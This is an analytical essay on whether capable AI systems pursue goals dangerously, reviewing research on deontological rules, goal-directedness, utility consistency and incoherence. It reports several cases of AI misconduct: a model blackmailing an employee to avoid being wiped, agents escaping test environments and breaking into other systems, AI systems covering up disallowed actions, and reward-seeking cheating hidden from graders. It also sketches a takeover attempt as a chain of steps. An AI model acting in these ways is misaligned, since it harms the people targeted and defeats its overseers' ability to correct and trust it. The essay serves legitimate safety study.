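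A very small change in wording can make a safe rule dangerous. "Don't kill innocent people" is about what the AI does now, but "Ensure that you don't kill innocent people", which is close to how some deontologists state the rule, can also be about the future. Read that way, it gives the AI a reason to control anyone who might make it kill. An AI with the second rule has an outcome preference, even though a philosopher would call it a deontologist.

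Other versions of deontology have different problems. An AI that would never use force might still think it permissible to persuade people that nobody should have children, and it might need to persuade only a few powerful leaders. Some deontologists deny that the number of people harmed matters in itself, and one proposal for choosing between harms is to toss a coin weighted by the number of people each would affect. D'Alessandro points out that if the choice were between human extinction and the death of half the population, the odds against extinction would be only two to one.

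*Absolutist AI* proposes adding absolute prohibitions. Carlsmith objects that an AI with such prohibitions might refuse any job with the slightest risk of breaking a rule. Developers could instead forbid only acts whose risk is above some threshold. But if every available act is above the threshold, the prohibition gives the AI no reason to choose an act that kills a thousand people over one that kills everybody.

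D'Alessandro assumes that developers can give an AI whatever moral principles they choose, and that the AI will follow them even to conclusions that almost nobody accepts. He expects that most people would give up a moral theory if they learned that it recommended extinction, but he doesn't think we can rely on an AI to do so. A language model that learned from human writing might well react as people do, so his scenario isn't a convincing forecast for such models. But it does show that an AI that follows moral rules isn't necessarily safe. He says little about training an AI to be virtuous, because virtue ethics has no widely accepted version that makes clear predictions about safety. Developers who try to give an AI a good character therefore have to test what it does.

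### What a moral opinion reveals

People can make the opposite mistake about an AI with utilitarian opinions, by assuming that it is the kind of system described in the argument about AI risk. For example, if a researcher asks a language model whether it is right to kill one person to save five and the model answers yes, people might naturally call it a consequentialist and then make this assumption.

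The answer is at most evidence that the model accepts ethical consequentialism. Even that is uncertain, because the model may only be repeating an answer common in philosophy books. The six steps concern a system's behavior and goals, and a model could consistently give utilitarian answers without pursuing any outcome across conversations. D'Alessandro holds that a morally aligned AI must both be able to apply its moral rules and let them guide most of what it does. A questionnaire mainly tests whether it can apply them.

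A powerful AI guided by utilitarian principles would be a reason to worry. D'Alessandro imagines one that sacrifices many human test subjects because this maximizes expected utility. He also discusses a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI could maximize pleasure by converting all human matter into a substance that does nothing but experience it. Bostrom would rather set aside a small part of the universe for human beings, even if this somewhat reduced total value. But an AI guided by deontological principles would also be a reason to worry if those principles imply that nobody should have children. In both cases, we need to know whether the AI acts on its principles and what they would lead it to do with great power.

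An AI can also recognize a moral objection and go ahead regardless. In one test with a fictional scenario, an AI whose goal is to serve American interests learns that an employee called Kyle is going to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that chose to blackmail him. The model called the situation an "ethical gray area" and acknowledged that using the affair could be considered blackmail, but decided that serving American interests was more important. If asked whether blackmail raises ethical problems, this model would presumably have said yes.

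### Training a model to give ethical advice

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to train Claude models not to behave like this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 three kinds of test in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15%.

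The results were much better when the examples included good reasons for refusing. To produce such examples, the researchers gave extra instructions to the model that wrote them, then removed those instructions before training. In the most effective version, they told the model to oppose deception, keep to established rules, argue openly against any rule it found unjust and leave the final decision to humans. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

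The researchers then tried examples in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why, into sections. For each section, Claude wrote a dilemma and an answer, then revised the answer to fit the section as closely as possible. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the large set of refusals, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. Without the revision, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases.

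This is good evidence that moral training can change what a model does, even in situations quite unlike the training. But the training didn't turn a consequentialist into a deontologist. Afterward, a model in the Kyle scenario considered what each of five options would involve. It decided to comply, partly because Kyle's superiors had approved the wipe and partly because blackmail would set a bad precedent for how AI systems behave under threat. The second reason is about consequences, so the model was still reasoning about results, but it was no longer willing to use blackmail to get them. In the inequality from the previous section, the training seems to have increased *I*, the AI's dislike of the methods it would have to use.

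Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of training on such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. The experimental models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less. We can therefore learn something about a model's conduct from its moral opinions, at least when the same training has shaped both. However, the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the tests when its character wasn't named Claude.

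The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the situations in which a model might misbehave, and that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also found that an improvement on the tests can carry over poorly to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

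Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the ethical reasons they do write down may become a less reliable guide to why they act.

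## What experiments and incidents show about each meaning

If models write down fewer of their reasons, researchers need other ways to find out how they think and what they pursue. They can examine a network's internals, observe how it responds to obstacles, or test whether its choices are consistent with one another. These methods measure different properties, and the six-step argument depends on different properties at different steps, so even a striking result about one property may not be evidence about the others.

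### A rhyme picked in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tested whether a language model, which writes one word at a time, can plan ahead. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". It might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or it might have chosen "rabbit" earlier and written the line to lead up to it.

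The researchers found that patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared in the model before it wrote the first word of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. Interventions like these worked in about 70% of cases across 25 poems.

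This is good evidence for step 2, the claim that systems doing hard tasks reason about results or act as if they did. The model represented an ending in advance and selected words that would lead to it, which is a short case of backward chaining. It could also write toward an ending that the researchers had forced on it, which a fixed habit wouldn't explain.

The second task on Ngo's list was to write a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and he thought it very likely that an AI could do this without becoming dangerous. The rhyme experiment doesn't contradict him, because he never denied that such an AI would plan. The model planned one line of verse, and nobody supposes that it was trying to change anything outside the poem.

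The finding weakens one reason for optimism. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI has met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected. Claude 3.5 Haiku also writes code and answers questions about medicine, so if it is harmless when it writes poetry, the reason can't be that it is narrow in the way a chess program is.

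### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

The third task on Ngo's list was the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

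A general-purpose language model and an expert produced this proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and made dozens of suggestions that amazed him, including how long a chain of one construction should be. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

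According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI, unlike other recent results. Torres (2026) likewise reports in *No. 035* that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

The proof supports step 1, because no fixed routine would have found it. It probably also supports step 2. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* accepts that multiplying large numbers doesn't require consequentialism, but argues that on complex problems a system can apply consequentialism to its own thinking, and gives the proof of Fermat's last theorem as an example. Someone proving a theorem tries a lemma because it might help prove the theorem. But the Lean code contains only the finished argument, so checking it shows that every step is valid, not how Claude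 decided which steps to try.

Ngo had thought that the argument for danger probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and events have supported his view. They are also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he had already allowed for superhuman theorem-proving without agency if a simple outer program directed the search, and here Alpöge did part of that program's job. The outcome therefore doesn't favor either view over the other.

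Yudkowsky thought a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorizing an enormous number of patterns and searching very deeply, while Ngo imagined a mind that understood mathematics better than people do. It is too early to tell which description fits Claude better. So far, specialists can make little sense of Alpöge's outline of the argument, and one told Quanta Magazine that it read as though "an insane person" had written it.

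Yudkowsky reacted to the proof with alarm. He wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but shows that the process works. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) considers Yudkowsky's prediction possible but suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

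This disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and neither side's answer would tell us what AI will pursue. Williams recalls a case that does bear on this, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to improve its chances. Claude did nothing like this. Bostrom was writing about a superintelligence, which could have carried out such a plan, so Claude's behavior is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But it does answer Ngo's question about the *first* AI able to do the task, which did not need the solar system's resources.

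When someone asked Claude to prove the hypothesis in an earlier attempt, it failed but found a different result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic reports that Claude volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. A system with goals of its own would sometimes do things that nobody had asked for. But mathematicians normally write up their results, and a model trained on their writing would be likely to offer to do the same.

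### How hard a model tries

If a model builds a poor tower of blocks, it may be unable to build a better one, or it may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources toward a goal it has been given, and measure it as

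(actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full ability − random score).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, if picking two blocks at random gives an average tower height of 15 cm, and a model averages 16.5 cm when its full ability would give 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.75. A less able model whose best possible average was 16.5 cm would score 1 for the same result.

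In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could choose from three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by several percent. To find out how well the model could measure, the researchers also gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well in the full task.

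Most of the eight models performed below their abilities, even with so few blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but still left it well below its ability.

The models did better at persisting once they had started. In another task, they had to build two towers of nearly equal height while one in five of their actions was replaced with a random one and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the best their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect when it only had to build a specified set of towers, but it lost that advantage when it also had to decide which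 ones to build.

This is evidence for step 3 in its weaker sense, in which a system pursues a goal within one task. Everitt and colleagues also found that models which tried harder at one task usually tried harder at the others, and concluded that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. This isn't evidence for the stronger sense of step 3, because a model can consistently try hard without keeping the same goal from one task to the next.

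The researchers acknowledge that they measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which would make it more likely to stop measuring. A low score could therefore indicate either a competing goal or weak goals. The models also date from early 2025, and developers have since trained agents to work on much longer tasks, so the low scores are a poor guide to today's systems.

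### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which Yudkowsky cited against Shah, was one of these incidents.

The incidents are much stronger evidence of persistence than the block towers are, because the agents got past barriers that people had put there to contain them. They show that an agent can treat a security boundary as one more obstacle between it and a result. This supports step 3 within a task. It also supports part of what the argument needs to get from step 2 to step 3, namely that a system will continue when people are in the way. The incidents are weaker evidence about an agent that someone is actively trying to switch off, because a barrier set up in advance is easier to ignore than an order to stop.

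At least three motives would explain this behaviour. The agent may have been trying to complete the task as it understood the instructions. It may have learned in training to get high marks by whatever method works. Or it may have wanted access to other systems for some purpose that would outlast the test. The first two motives end with the task, and only the third would support the argument as far as step 5. Evidence that an agent hid what it had done wouldn't show which motive it had, since an agent that only wants a good mark also has a reason to hide its cheating from the marker.

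We would learn more by observing what agents with unrelated tasks do with access they no longer need. If they all used it to get the same thing, that would be evidence for the stronger sense of step 3.

People who study models disagree about whether evidence of this kind already exists. In one online discussion, a participant argued that models don't like completing tasks in any strategic sense, because they don't try to get more tasks or persuade users to supply them. The participant thought a model just wants to carry out the instructions in front of it. A researcher who tests models for deceptive behaviour disagreed. The researcher's team had varied its tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove possible explanations one at a time, and concluded that neither following instructions nor confusion could account for all of the results. The researcher thought the explanation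 had to include preferences about what happens after the current episode.

The first participant's observation is a good objection to the idea that models crave tasks in general. But a model without that craving could still have another goal, such as avoiding retraining, so both participants may be right about the behaviour they have seen.

### Models that rank outcomes consistently

Step 4 holds that one utility function will come to describe a capable system's choices. Testing it requires evidence about how consistent those choices are with one another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such evidence by writing descriptions of 500 outcomes, showing models two descriptions at a time, and asking which outcome they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

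They then looked for numbers that would predict the answers. In their method, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that a model prefers outcome A to outcome B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If A's average is one point higher and the square root is also one, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose A half the time.

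The larger and more capable a model was, the better such numbers described its answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers checked formed a circular preference like Dana's. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued people's lives differently depending on which country they lived in.

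Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested surveys of language models' values and found that the models' preferences changed with small differences in how a question was presented. A model that has to choose between saving a life in one country and saving a life in another can't answer that they matter equally. Asking with the options in both orders helps, since a model that always picks the first option will come out as indifferent. But a very slight tendency can still look like a value judgment when researchers convert it into a ratio of lives.

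Forced choices also assume the completeness axiom that Thornley questions. If someone makes Omar choose between the mountains and the sea, he will name one, and the data won't show the gap in his preferences. To find gaps like his, researchers would have to let models decline to choose, and then check whether slightly improving one option changes the answer.

The study is still decent evidence that more capable models give more consistent rankings. Step 4 would predict this, but a less worrying explanation is that human writing contains many opinions about which outcomes are better, and a model that has learned them well will give consistent answers. A good pollster could likewise predict how voters rank 20 policies without wanting any of them. Step 4 requires the ranking to govern what the system does, and the open-ended questions tested only what models said. Even a ranking that governed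 a model's actions might apply only to its current task.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Other research seems to point the opposite way. In 2023, AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of acquaintances to rate animals, people, machines and organizations for intelligence and coherence. They tended to rate the more intelligent ones as less coherent. He called this the "hot mess" theory of misalignment, and suggested that highly intelligent AI might be too disorganized to pursue a bad goal consistently.

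Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested a version of this idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They define incoherence as

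variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Two archers, Ana and Ben, both aim at the centre of a target. Ana's arrows always land 4 cm to the left, so her squared bias is 16, her variance is 0 and her incoherence is 0. Ben's arrows land 3 cm to the left half the time and 3 cm to the right the other half, so his bias is 0, his variance is 9 and his incoherence is 1, the highest possible. Ben is still the better shot, because his arrows land closer to the centre.

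The researchers tested models on difficult science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, among other things. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, but often more coherent on easy tasks. The researchers concluded that future AI may cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

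A 2026 LessWrong post argues that the paper "overstates its case". Its complaint that the measurements don't support such a broad conclusion seems right, partly because incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error (squared bias plus variance). If a larger model reduces its squared bias from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though it now hits its target much more reliably. The paper reports a similar pattern in small networks trained to imitate an optimizer, whose bias fell faster than their variance as they grew.

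The paper also measures errors against the answer the researchers wanted. A hidden goal that didn't affect a model's answers to science questions would therefore not change its measured incoherence on them. The results are useful evidence about how models fail at assigned tasks, but they don't show whether the models have other goals.

### From incoherence to safety

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures how much models' errors vary, and *Utility Engineering* measures whether their preferences are consistent. The six-step argument mostly depends on a third property, the sustained pursuit of one goal. Someone can have any of these properties without the others, so a finding that models are incoherent does not by itself show that the argument fails at step 4.

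- Ben's arrows land in different places, but he might spend his whole life trying to win the same championship.
- Dana ranks fruit in a circle, but she could also spend 20 years building up a business.
- A retired judge might rank 500 outcomes in the same order every time you asked, and then take up a new hobby each month.

*Utility Engineering* seems to find that models become more coherent as they improve, while *The Hot Mess of AI* seems to find that they may become less so. These findings don't contradict each other, because a model can rank outcomes more consistently and also make errors that are more random.

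The definition of "coherence" was a problem even before anyone measured it. In his instructions, Sohl-Dickstein asked how well a single utility function explains a thing's behaviour, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. One reader pointed out that the first two criteria favour things with simple goals, such as a thermostat. An adult wants more things than an infant does, and so looks less coherent by those criteria, despite being much better at getting what it wants.

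Another participant in that discussion suggested separating how well something organizes its parts from how much it can organize. Google was probably better organized when it had ten employees, but it can do far more now. Someone worried about Google's power wouldn't be reassured to learn that its departments often work against each other. The participant also observed that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human but is much less dangerous to the wild animals living near it.

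However, random errors could make an AI safer. Suppose that taking over requires 20 steps, that an AI has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and that a single mistake would expose it. It would succeed only about 12% of the time. In the inequality from the discussion of mixed motives, random errors reduce *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They don't change *G*, how much the AI would gain, or *I*, how much it dislikes the methods. An unreliable AI that wants power might therefore decide not to try, or it might try and fail.

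How much protection this gives depends on whether the AI can correct its mistakes. A programmer who makes an error on every tenth line can still finish a working program by testing and fixing it. Developers are also trying hard to make agents more reliable over long tasks, because customers will pay for it. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces variance. The accidents they predict could also be very serious if the AI is running a power grid.

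The more interesting doubt about step 4 is whether greater ability makes a system's goals merge into one. One sceptic noted that people become more capable by making money, meeting powerful people and learning about the world, but become more coherent by reflecting on what they want, which leaves less time for becoming capable. Someone can also learn acrobatics without making it part of a larger plan. If AI resembles people in this respect, it may become extremely capable and still have many unrelated goals.

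Others replied that coherence is a property of tasks rather than minds. Any process that completes a long and complicated task has to keep thousands of actions aimed at the same result, whatever the network directing them is generally like. The sceptic found this more plausible and thought that, if it was right, people should worry less about goals stored in a network's weights. That follows if each task starts afresh, but the argument is less reassuring if one agent runs for months and carries its memories and plans between jobs, because a single task could then last long enough for power to become useful.

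### Experiments that would separate reasoning from motivation

Most of these results fit both Ngo's view and Yudkowsky's, because the researchers gave a model one goal and measured how well it pursued it. They could test whether the model also has goals of its own by changing what they ask for while keeping the required skills the same, as Christiano's objection suggested.

Researchers could use the measure from Everitt and colleagues to test whether a model plans only for whoever asks. They might put the model in charge of transport in a simulated town and ask it to get as many people as possible to travel by bus in some runs and by car in others. They would also test the necessary skills separately, in case one goal is harder to achieve. If the model plans only for whoever asks, it should use its abilities equally well for both goals, scoring perhaps 0.9 each time. If it scored 0.9 for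 buses and 0.6 for cars, something other than the prompt would be affecting its work.

One such gap wouldn't be alarming, since training might have given the model a mild dislike of traffic. Comparing models would be more important, since the gaps should grow with skill at long tasks if Soares is right, but needn't if Ngo is. The goals would have to be harmless, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will work badly on harmful goals for reasons we want it to have.

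A different experiment would test step 5. Researchers could offer an agent something useful, such as extra computing time, that it can use only after the current task is over. Accepting would slightly lower the agent's score on that task, so an agent that cares only about the task would have no reason to accept. If agents kept accepting across many unrelated tasks, with no instruction to plan ahead, they would probably have preferences about the more distant future. The researchers would need to check that the agents understood the offer, because an agent that misread it might accept by mistake.

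Behaviour alone may not show what drives an agent, because different motives can produce the same actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The researchers first checked what their agent could do, so that they wouldn't mistake inability for a lack of goals. They then altered its environment and gave it tasks with more than one goal. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult and with goals it had to reach on the way to others, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers then used the probes to test whether the network contained information relevant to the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

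Finding a representation of a goal in a network doesn't establish that the network pursues that goal. A reader of a detective story keeps track of the murderer's goal without sharing it, and a probe of the reader's brain might detect that goal. The couplet experiment went further because the researchers changed the planned word and saw the rest of the line change with it. Researchers could try the same with an agent halfway through a long task by replacing its internal representation of the assigned goal with another. If the agent then worked only toward the new goal, the old one was probably just an input to its planning. If it kept drifting toward an end that was part of neither goal, that end presumably came from training.

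This would work only for goals that the network represents. Yudkowsky's cat catches mice even though most parts of its brain do no forecasting, and an agent might similarly have learned to gather resources without any internal representation of having them. Researchers could find that kind of goal only by giving the agent many different tasks and watching what it does.
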